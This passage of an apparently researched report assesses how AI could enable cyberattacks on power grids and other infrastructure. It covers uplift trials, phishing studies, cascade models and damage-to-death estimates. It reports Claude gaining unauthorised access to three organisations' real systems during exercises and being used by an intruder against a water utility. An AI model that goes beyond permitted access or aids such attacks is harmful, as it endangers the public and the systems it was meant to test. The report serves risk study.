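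A hacking competition gives a larger but less reliable comparison. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it overall, but at 1.7 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so more committed teams may have been more likely to use it. The smaller gap among the best teams, which probably resemble each other more, suggests that part of the overall advantage came from the teams themselves. Some weaker teams were 12.5% slower with AI because they could not tell when their agents had gone wrong.

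RAND's tasks did not include industrial equipment, and no published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps people attack it, even though attackers were using AI to write scripts for industrial controllers by August 2026. This gap is important because far fewer hackers understand turbines than office computers, so AI could help them more in a plant than in an office.

On-screen help from AI does not always carry over to physical work, as a biology trial shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI and others with only the internet. Models score well on written biology tests, yet 5.2% of the people with AI finished the series, compared with 6.6% of the others. These percentages represent about four and five people, too few to rule out a modest benefit. An attacker who works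 entirely through a network does not need the manual skills that held these beginners back, but still has to understand how a physical process will respond.

### Phishing and persuasion

Many intrusions begin with phishing messages, which trick people into opening a link or revealing a password. In 2024, Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested AI-written phishing on 101 volunteers in four groups. Among those sent generic spam, 12% clicked on a link. The share was 54% for personalised emails that AI researched and wrote without help, the same as for emails by human experts. It was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

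Experts did equally well without AI, so the increase in clicks from 12% to 54% does not measure AI's uplift. AI reduced the labour, because a model can research thousands of victims at little cost, while an expert has to research each one personally. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for AI emails could be anywhere from a third to three quarters. The researchers counted clicks, and a click does not necessarily give an attacker access to anything important.

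Persuasion trials usually measure whether people change their opinions. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, the odds that they moved towards its view were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. In a British experiment that year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

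Persuasive models can also weaken false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

None of this establishes that AI makes people more likely to pass a rumour on or join a mob. Someone can agree with a claim and do nothing, or forward an alarming video they only half believe. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs (2025) studied about 91,000 misleading posts on X and found that AI-made ones were more likely to go viral, even though they were slightly less believable. The study was observational and covered only posts that users had flagged as misleading, so it may have missed AI-made posts that nobody noticed. It still suggests that opinion trials may measure the wrong thing. In the earlier example of a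 forwarded rumour, the important change was in the share of readers who forwarded it, which these trials did not measure.

### Tests of AI for defence

Defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) had Claude reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. PNNL estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. Some of the attacks had more than 100 steps, AFCEA reports. When one of the tools the researchers had supplied failed, Claude found another way to continue.

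The main benefit for defenders is that they can repeat tests. When staging an attack takes three hours instead of weeks, engineers can fix a weakness and run the attack again the same day to check the repair, whereas they may otherwise test only once. But the researchers chose the attacks and built software to help Claude carry them out, so the test does not show that Claude could have planned them alone. PNNL also estimated the time saved itself, without having a group of human experts do the same work for comparison. A water company would still need staff and money to fix any weaknesses the tests found.

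There is less evidence that AI can stop an attack in progress. Booz Allen reported that its countermeasures, which include leading an attacking model towards decoys, cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The company announced the result together with a product that uses such decoys. Decoys may work less well once attackers learn to expect them. In a test by the security company Simbian, 11 models fell well short of working as defenders on their own, SecurityBrief US reports.

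### Why a test score is not a rate of injury

AISI's tests measure access, and Booz Allen's measure access and control. Injury also depends on the later links, whether people are exposed and whether safeguards fail, so a model that succeeds in 12 of 12 tests would not injure people in every attack. These links can greatly reduce the chance of injury. In the first section's ski-lift example, one attempt on a randomly chosen lift had a 0.44% chance of injuring someone.

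Suppose a model could get into every lift without fail. The chance of injury would rise only to 0.69%, because the neglected lifts, which account for almost all the danger, were already easy to get into. Now suppose it could also make every lift move dangerously, so that it scored 100% on any test of access or control. One lift in ten is neglected, people are aboard 30% of the time, and the brake and staff fail 41% of the time at neglected lifts and 1% at the others:

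0.1 × 0.30 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.015

Even the perfect attacker would injure someone in only 1.5% of attempts. If the model also waited until people were aboard, the chance of injury would rise to 5%. To raise it further, the model would have to defeat the brake or the staff, just as intruders tried to defeat the safety system at the Saudi plant. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real equipment. It is also the main difficulty in estimating risk from test scores, which a later section covers.

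AI could still cause many more injuries by making attempts cheaper. At $168 each, a thousand runs like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, which a criminal gang could afford. Failed attempts can also cause harm. Yeniçağ notes that industrial control systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so a clumsy attack may stop a vital service even if the intruder never gains control. A laboratory would record such an attempt as a failure. Similarly, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that AI security research often assumes a controlled test environment, while real infrastructure runs continuously and includes old equipment.

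Tests can also understate what AI systems can do. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving with more than 100 million. A determined government could use far more tokens and have an expert guide the model when it got stuck. AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. Published results also go out of date quickly. PNNL ran its water-plant test in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic no longer counts among its most capable models.

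There is some direct evidence that these skills work outside the laboratory. Anthropic reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during three security exercises. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left it connected. In a real attack on Mexican government organisations, an intruder used Claude to identify a water utility's management system as a possible route to the utility's equipment. Help Net Security reports that the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

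Attackers may soon be able to use such models without a company watching. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their models and block users, but nobody can do this once anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and Haigh expects some to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports.

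## The theory of cascading failure between networks

Someone who breaks into the controls of one power station can switch off only that station. A whole region loses power only if the failure spreads to equipment the intruder never reached. Researchers use mathematical models and records of past blackouts, most of which began with storms or faults, to study how failures spread. The models show how a small failure can become a very large one, but their results conflict on whether linking networks makes this more likely.

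### How one failure causes another

Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 began in Switzerland. At 3:01 a.m., current jumped from a power line to a tree and the line switched off. Its electricity moved at once to other lines, one of which could carry the extra load for only about 15 minutes. UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the inquiry by Europe's association of grid operators, found that the Swiss controllers did not know about this limit. Ten minutes after the first failure, they phoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 megawatts less. Italy could have cut its demand by more than ten times that amount by switching off the pumps that refill its hydroelectric reservoirs.

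At 3:25 the overloaded line also hit a tree and failed, probably because it had sagged from its own heat. Within about 12 seconds, automatic devices had disconnected Italy from the rest of the European grid. The country was now using more electricity than it generated. Power plants shut down one after another, which widened the gap, and the system collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

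Components seldom break in a cascade like this, according to *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004). Usually a protective device disconnects them, often before they can be damaged. These devices can make a blackout larger, but they also shorten it, because engineers can switch intact equipment back on. In Italy, power was back in nearly all of the north by 8 a.m. and throughout Sicily by 9:40 p.m.

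Protective devices rarely disconnect many lines at once. In data from two US grids, *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) found that a group of lines was only about 6% as likely to switch off together as a group half its size. Most large blackouts happen only after a long sequence of failures, which may give operators time to stop them.

A failure can also spread because one service loses another that it needs. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguished four types of interdependence in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). Their definitions, which Penn State World Campus reproduces in a course on health care, are still useful for tracing how an attack might spread:

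- **Physical:** each service needs something the other produces or delivers. A railway brings coal to a power station, and the station powers the railway.
- **Cyber:** a service needs information from computers, as a power grid does from its remote control system.
- **Geographic:** equipment for different services is in the same place. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under one bridge, a fire can cut both, even though neither needs the other.
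- **Logical:** the services affect each other in some other way, often through people's decisions. Cheap petrol, for example, can fill the roads with holidaymakers.

A digital attack is most likely to enter through a cyber dependence, but the harm can spread through other kinds of dependence. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut the largest fuel pipeline in the United States because ransomware had infected its office computers. Drivers who feared a shortage then emptied petrol stations across the south-east, which made the shortage worse.

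### The branching model

Dobson and colleagues describe a cascade as something like a family tree. A disturbance causes θ failures on average, each of these causes an average of λ more, and so on. If λ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the expected total is:

θ + θλ + θλ² + … = θ/(1 − λ)

With ten initial failures and λ = 0.5, successive rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. With λ = 0.9, they add 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, for a total of 100. The forwarded rumour in an earlier section follows the same rule.

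| λ | Expected total from 10 initial failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 283 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 3,162 |

As λ approaches 1, the expected total number of failures grows without limit and predicts the size of any single event poorly, because most cascades stop well short of the average while a few are many times larger. When λ reaches 1, the probability of a given number of failures falls only slowly as the number rises. Above 1, a cascade can keep growing until the network runs out of components. At λ = 1.1, a cascade that starts with ten failures would do this more than 80% of the time.

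Real grids usually seem to be well below this point. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) calculated a λ of 0.28 from a utility's records of failed lines, which would turn ten initial failures into about 14. Even so, the spread of failures raised the share of events with more than five failed lines from 0.2% to 2.7%.

λ can also be dangerously high on some days even when its average is low. Dobson and colleagues expect λ to rise with the load on the grid, because a heavily loaded line has less room for electricity diverted from elsewhere. A grid whose λ averages 0.28 over several years could have a λ much closer to 1 on the hottest afternoon. Operators can lower λ by running lines further below their limits, but this means carrying less power or building more lines.

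Under this formula, an attacker could cause a larger cascade by raising either θ or λ. If AI helped intruders disable twice as many sites at once, θ would double and so would the expected total. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.95 would have the same effect without any additional break-ins. Hiding a problem from operators could raise λ because they would do less to stop the spread. An alarm failure in Ohio in 2003 hid a problem from operators by accident.

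### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models the connections between components, which the branching model leaves out. It describes two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each network consists of nodes (the stations or computers) joined by random links. Each power station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster, the largest connected part of its own network.

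The cascade then proceeds in rounds:

1. A random share of the power stations fail, and so do the computers that depend on them.
2. These losses cut some of the remaining power stations off from the main cluster of the grid. They fail too, along with their computers.
3. The communication network has now lost more computers and breaks into pieces. Computers outside its main cluster fail, and their power stations fail with them.
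4. This cuts off more power stations, and the process repeats until no further nodes fail.

A network's main cluster survives only if a large enough share of nodes remains after the initial failure. In random networks where each node has k links on average, the coupled pair needs a share of at least about 2.46/k, while a single network needs only 1/k (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*). With an average of four links per node, those shares are about 61% and 25%, so the pair collapses after losing about 39% of its nodes, while a single network can lose up to 75% before its main cluster disappears.

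The equations also give the share of nodes still working at the end of the cascade, here for k = 4:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each coupled network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as the initial loss rises, but the working share of the pair drops from 37% to zero when the initial loss rises from 38% to 40%. Havlin and colleagues show that a cascade near this threshold can continue for many rounds with little further loss and then suddenly destroy the whole system. During those rounds, operators might think the cascade was ending.

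Coupling also reverses a result about hubs, the few nodes with many links. A single network with hubs withstands random failures well, because most failures hit nodes with few links. In the coupled model, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off, so networks with hubs become more fragile than others with the same average number of links.

The sudden collapse requires strong dependence between the networks. Havlin and colleagues describe a version of the model in which some nodes can work without a partner, such as a computer with an emergency power supply. When enough nodes are independent, the two networks fail gradually, as a single network does. Backup power at some sites can therefore protect sites without it, by keeping the rest of the network connected.

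### What happened in Italy

Buldyrev and colleagues used the Italian blackout as their main real-world example. They wrote that power-station shutdowns had disabled parts of the Internet communication network, which then caused more power stations to fail. To illustrate this, they mapped both networks, assumed that each server depended on the nearest power station, and showed how losing one station could break up both networks.

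UCTE's official inquiry instead blamed the blackout mainly on the failure to reconnect the first line, the slow and inadequate response to the overload, unstable voltages in Italy, and trees too close to the lines. It did not list a communications failure among the main causes, and it said that a cyberattack was not to blame.

Communications did fail later and delayed the recovery. From 8:50 a.m., the grid operator had no remote monitoring of the area around Naples for over three hours, or of the area around Palermo for nearly four and a half, which complicated restoring power to the centre and south. The blackout is therefore good evidence that interdependence can prolong an outage, but weak evidence that it can start one. The model's mathematics does not depend on the blackout, but the blackout was the main reason to think the model described real events.

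### Objections from the physics of power grids

Many network models assume that a failure spreads to neighbouring nodes, as a disease spreads between people who meet. But electricity takes every available path, in proportions set by physics, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) tested whether this difference matters by removing nodes from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid. It compared the loss of connections to generators, which a map can show, with the size of the blackout in a simulation of power flows.

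The correlation between the map-based measure and blackout size was only 0.48, so the map accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. For random failures the correlation was 0.21. Many disturbances that removed less than a tenth of the connections still caused very large blackouts. A map is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of a particular failure, although the two measures followed similar trends when averaged over many simulations.

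This objection does not make grids look safer. In the simulation, removing ten random nodes, at most 3% of the nodes in any area, cut off an average of 20% of the power. The simulation simplified real grids, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting blackouts.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, challenged the idea that coupling is harmful. They linked a 2,383-node model of Poland's grid to a communication network and made 5% of the nodes fail at random. When a line was overloaded, a control centre could use the communication network to reduce demand or generation before the line failed.

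Connecting more of the power grid's nodes to the communication network helped the grid cope better, whether batteries kept all the communication equipment running or equipment could fail where power was lost. Coupling harmed the grid only if generators stopped the moment their communication equipment failed, a design that engineers try to avoid. In the model based on Buldyrev and colleagues' work, by contrast, any coupling increased the risk, because the communication network could pass on failures but could not help stop them.

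*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that moderate coupling was best. Adding some connections between two grids reduced the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the other could absorb extra load. With too many connections, the grids passed more failures to each other. The effect of coupling therefore depends on whether the connections mainly absorb load or spread failures.

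Korkali and colleagues' result is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for accidents, because their model assumes that measurements are accurate and that the control centre sends sensible commands. An intruder in the control centre could send harmful commands to every connected site, so the connections that limit the damage from accidents could help the attacker. The simulations tested only random failures, so they do not show how large this effect would be.

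### How often very large blackouts happen

Blackout records provide a check on the theory because they include all the ways that failures spread in practice. Carreras, Newman and Dobson analysed reports from 1984 to 2006 in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016). They found a heavy tail, which means that very large blackouts were much more common than a bell curve or similar distribution would suggest. Over much of the size range, doubling the size roughly halved the number of blackouts at least that large.

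Their figures imply that 1,000 blackouts in the western grid over 200 years would include 243 of more than 1,000 megawatts, 45 of more than 5,000 and 18 of more than 10,000. A blackout of more than 10,000 megawatts would therefore happen about once every 11 years. An analyst who assumed the same average size, but a probability that fell exponentially with size, would expect one that large only about once in 250 years, underestimating the frequency more than twentyfold.

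Large blackouts may also do more total harm than medium ones, despite being rarer. Carreras and colleagues estimated costs from the power lost and the length of the outage. On their main assumption, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 megawatts. If cost depended only on the power lost, they carried less than three times the risk. Deaths depend on similar factors, so large blackouts probably cause most of the deaths from failures of the main grid.

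*Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found no decrease in the frequency of large US blackouts over the same period. Blackouts were more common in late summer and midwinter, when heat or cold makes losing power more dangerous.

The records are least informative about the largest possible events. The biggest blackout in the western data was about 30,000 megawatts, while a total failure of that grid would be about 150,000. Carreras and colleagues could not tell whether a total failure was rare or extremely unlikely. Ahmad and Dobson (2026) faced the same problem in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, which used six years of local network records from a utility in the north-eastern United States. The worst event in those records involved 1,540 outages, and they roughly estimated the maximum at 5,000. They argue that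 extending the trend beyond the worst recorded event is very uncertain but better than ignoring larger events.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the heavy tail. One theory is that growing demand pushes a grid towards its limits until a blackout prompts engineers to strengthen it, which keeps λ close to 1. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen (2005) questioned this theory because the intervals between blackouts did not fit the pattern they expected from such a system. Carreras and colleagues replied that the timing of the initial failures cannot be used to infer how they spread.

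*Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) suggests another possible explanation, that blackout sizes reflect how unevenly demand is distributed. A few cities use far more electricity than most towns, so a failure that cuts off one of them causes a very large blackout even if few lines fail. If this is right, a heavy tail does not show that the grid is close to λ = 1, and an attacker might need to do less to cause a large blackout than the number of failed lines suggests. The low measured λ of 0.28 fits this explanation, though it comes from one set of data.

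### From failed nodes to casualties

Theory and records make it credible that a limited attack could occasionally black out a large region, but they do not show how many sites an attacker would have to disable. The 39% threshold applies to random networks with four links per node, in which every node depends completely on one partner. Real grids have backup supplies, operators who intervene and lines that follow geography, so they could fail after much smaller losses or survive much larger ones.

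The number of failed nodes is also a poor measure of harm to people. One substation may serve a hospital and another an empty warehouse, and the models do not include how long either building is without power. In Italy, almost the whole grid failed and nearly 57 million people lost power, but Electricity Forum's *Massive Power Failure Sweeps Across Italy* reported only three deaths as a direct result. Two elderly women fell down stairs, and another woman died of burns after a candle set her clothes on fire.

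The true toll may have been much higher. If people were without power for half a day on average, the earlier estimate of about ten excess deaths per million people per day would imply about 285 deaths. That would be a mass-casualty event, even though nearly all the equipment was intact and working again within a day. A smaller cascade could kill more people if attackers kept reversing the repairs, a possibility that none of these models includes.

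## Scenario models of large AI-enabled attacks

A scenario model starts from a particular disaster, such as a week-long blackout across a third of the United States, and estimates what attackers would need to cause it and how much harm would follow. Unlike the theory of cascades, these models include the attackers and the length of the outage. Most of them measure harm in dollars, though, and converting dollars to deaths is much less reliable than the other steps.

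### A $100 billion attack on the US grid

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, examines how AI might help someone do $100 billion of damage by attacking the American grid. The paper estimates that this much damage would require about 100 million people to lose power for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

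The 2015 attack in Ukraine, which cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, allows a rough check:

100,000,000 people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours

The first figure is about 12,400 times the second, but a customer in the second figure is an electricity account, which can serve several people. If each account served 2.5 people, the Ukrainian attack caused 3.4 million person-hours without power, and the ratio falls to about 5,000, which still rounds to four orders of magnitude. The true ratio is probably higher, because this estimate applies the longest wait, six hours, to every account.

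A later outage may narrow the gap. Power failed in Caracas on 3 January 2026 while US forces were seizing President Nicolás Maduro, and Fortune (2026) attributes the blackout to manipulation of the grid's control systems rather than to bombs. If we assume that this manipulation cut power to three million people for two hours, the $100 billion scenario would be about 2,800 times as large as the outage, or closer to three orders of magnitude.

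Van der Merwe considers two ways to keep that many people without power for a week. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, so that the power stays off until someone repairs or replaces it. Or they could set off a cascading blackout and then sustain it. They would have to sustain it because a cascade leaves most equipment intact, and engineers can usually restart an intact grid within a day or two, as they did in Italy in 2003.

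Neither pathway turned out to have a single technical obstacle that AI might remove. The main constraint seems to be the ability to coordinate different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Knake had reached a similar view in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He thought such an attack "extremely difficult but not impossible", and expected it to take months of planning and significant resources.

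A hypothetical example shows how much the number of targets matters. A small attack needs at least 5 of 10 prepared sites to fail on the same night, and a large one needs at least 50 of 100. The sites fail independently.

| Chance that each site fails | Small attack succeeds | Large attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

For the weaker attacker, the small attack is already a serious danger, but the large one is very unlikely to succeed. If the attacker improves moderately at each site, the large attack becomes almost certain to work. A long history without a large attack may therefore be weak evidence about how soon one could become feasible, and smaller attacks would provide earlier warning.

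The example assumes that the sites fail independently. If all 100 had the same controller with the same flaw, the large attack would have roughly a 40% chance even with the weaker attacker, because exploiting the flaw would work at nearly all the sites or nearly none. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL, 2025) argues that solar panels and batteries can make the grid more resilient by greatly increasing the number of targets an attacker must disrupt. But it also notes that start-ups and other companies now control the power from many of these devices as a group. If one company's systems can switch thousands of devices, the number of devices is a poor guide to how hard an attack would be.

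AI might also do some of the coordinating. AISI's tests suggest that breaking into a network is becoming easy. But the tests did not require a model to stay hidden in 200 networks for months or to act in all of them at once, so they are not evidence about the constraint that van der Merwe identifies.

### Why a smaller threshold might be more useful

Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed specifically at it. An AI system that let less skilled attackers coordinate hundreds of intrusions would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so an AI company that waited for this danger before acting would be late. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack without AI. They seem to hold back outside an active conflict because they fear retaliation or escalation, and making the attack easier would not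 remove that fear.

This argument is about what should set off an alarm and does not show that the attack is unlikely. Its reasoning about states is weakest in wartime, when a government may already be suffering the retaliation it feared. McDonnell (2026) reports in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, but a senior energy official told McDonnell that the grid's growth was giving adversaries more to attack.

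To GovAI, attacks that cause $10 billion in damage seem qualitatively easier, and this amount may be a more useful threshold for deciding when an AI system needs extra safeguards. If damage is proportional to the number of people who lose power and the number of days they go without it, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people losing power for a week. That is still about 500 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015. Even this threshold is probably too high for someone concerned with casualties, as the conversion to deaths below suggests.

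### From a test score to a yearly loss

Van der Merwe works backwards from a disaster, while Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, work forwards from an AI system's test results. They built nine models of different kinds of attack. Two cover sabotage at critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity utilities, one for a small facility and one for a large one. Both assume attackers at the second-highest of five levels of skill and resources.

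Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances that each step succeeds. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 kinds of intruder activity, and usually leave out any step whose failure would not stop the attack. For each remaining step, the experts estimate how likely it is to succeed if the previous one did. This is the right question, for the reason the ski-lift example gave, but it is hard to answer. The experts have to imagine the badly defended utilities that are left after each step, and if they keep picturing a typical utility, the product will be too low.

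These invented figures for a small utility show how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 5 | 6 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $60 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $15 million | $65 million |

The expected loss rises more than fourfold, even though no single factor more than doubles. Most of the added loss comes from a greater number of successful attacks, which rises from an expected 0.3 a year to about 1.1, while the damage from each one increases only slightly. A test that measured only the chance of success would miss about 70% of the increase in expected loss.

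Murray and colleagues used two sets of test problems to connect the factors to AI. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. The experts estimated each factor again, assuming that attackers had an AI system able to solve every problem up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible losses. Because each run used only one expert's ranges, the results account for the fact that experts who are pessimistic about one factor tend to be pessimistic about the others.

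The test scores are the only direct measurements of AI. The figures for attacks without AI come from incident data and case studies, corrected by a specialist who reviewed each model. The estimates of how AI changes those figures are all judgements, as is the assumption that every attacker has unrestricted use of the system. Neither benchmark is designed to test sabotage of industrial equipment, so linking success on the benchmark problems to stopping a turbine also requires judgement.

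Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom the researchers approached estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario model, which covered ransomware at small companies. For the other eight, including utilities, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by playing five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less effect from an AI system that could solve harder problems, which is illogical if that system can also solve the easier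 ones. The human experts made mistakes too. For example, one estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they had ignored the starting figure.

Seven of the nine models showed a higher risk with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That advice applies most strongly to the infrastructure models, because nobody has compared their simulated estimates with those of a human panel. For now, the method is mainly useful for making people state which factor they disagree about. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes setting limits on risk with Bayesian networks, the kind of linked probability model that Murray and colleagues use.

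### Worms that destroy data

Coordination is less of an obstacle for a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer, because its creator does not have to choose the targets once it is released. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that the WannaCry worm of 2017 cost about $1 billion and that NotPetya, a few weeks later, cost about $10 billion. An accidental "kill switch" halted WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. With modest changes, either worm could plausibly have cost around $100 billion.

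Unlike an attack on the grid, a worm has a narrow technical bottleneck. It needs what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, a way to take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. Both 2017 worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Someone leaked them that April, and attackers had used them in both worms within two months, which is good evidence that the exploit was the scarce part. Individual hackers regularly released large worms until about 2005, when better security made it too hard for most of them, so many people might be willing to do it again.

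Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters in rounds of 17 to 21 people. They asked how the risk from computer worms would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop an elite exploit. By default, respondents had to assume that the AI system had no safeguards and that anyone could download it. In this scenario, the median estimate of the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

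These figures are conditional, so they are not forecasts for 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Claude Mythos is much better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey. They do not think the condition has been met, because when they wrote, nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

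AI might also help attackers get around the bottleneck. In 2026, researchers built a prototype AI-driven worm in an isolated virtual environment. According to Scientific American, this kind of worm does not depend on one weakness and can learn, unlike older worms, which could only follow their designers' instructions. If such a worm could spread by combining ordinary flaws, attackers without an elite exploit would be less constrained than the survey assumed.

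The most obvious way for a worm to kill people is by disabling hospitals. WannaCry infected more than 80 British hospitals, but for less than a day, and researchers detected no rise in deaths. If a worm disabled 80 hospitals as thoroughly as ordinary ransomware does, the lower of the added risks used earlier implies about 76 extra deaths, a mass-casualty event. WannaCry therefore reached enough hospitals to cause such an event, but did not disrupt them for long enough. NotPetya did ten times as much financial damage, mostly by stopping large companies, but there is no reason to think it was ten times as dangerous to patients.

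### Turning dollars into deaths

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure may kill people, but for simplicity they count only economic harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) similarly use economic impact to represent severity when they compare 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Measuring in dollars makes different harms easy to add up, but the total doesn't show whether anyone dies.

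For blackouts, we can get from dollars to deaths through the number of people affected and the days they spend without power. New York's blackout of 2003 caused about 90 excess deaths among roughly 8 million people in about a day, or 11.25 per million people per day. GovAI's scenario comes to 700 million person-days:

700 × 11.25 ≈ 7,900 deaths

The scenario costs $143 per person-day, or about $13 million per death. The person-day figure looks reasonable compared with the 2003 blackout, which published estimates say cost about $4 billion to $10 billion in total. For 50 million people over one day, that is $80 to $200 per person, before adjusting for inflation.

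In an older and better-known scenario, published in 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers disabling 50 of the almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States. According to Insurance Journal's summary, 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. Fortune (2015) reports that the outage lasts about four days and causes $243 billion in damage. That is about $650 per person per day, more than four times the cost in GovAI's scenario. In the extreme version, the hackers disable 100 generators and the damage exceeds $1 trillion.

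The difference is partly due to what the researchers counted. *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion* reports that Lloyd's included supply chain disruption and added up losses over five years. The Lloyd's scenario also includes a rise in mortality. At New York's rate, 93 million people without power for four days would suffer about 4,200 excess deaths, or one for every $58 million in losses.

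| Outage | Million person-days | Damage | Deaths at New York's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 0.14 | Not estimated here | 1 or 2 |
| Smallest with 50 deaths | 4.4 | $0.6 billion, at GovAI's price | 50 |
| A tenth of GovAI's scenario | 70 | $10 billion | 790 |
| Lloyd's scenario, 2015 | 372 | $243 billion | 4,200 |
| GovAI's scenario | 700 | $100 billion | 7,900 |

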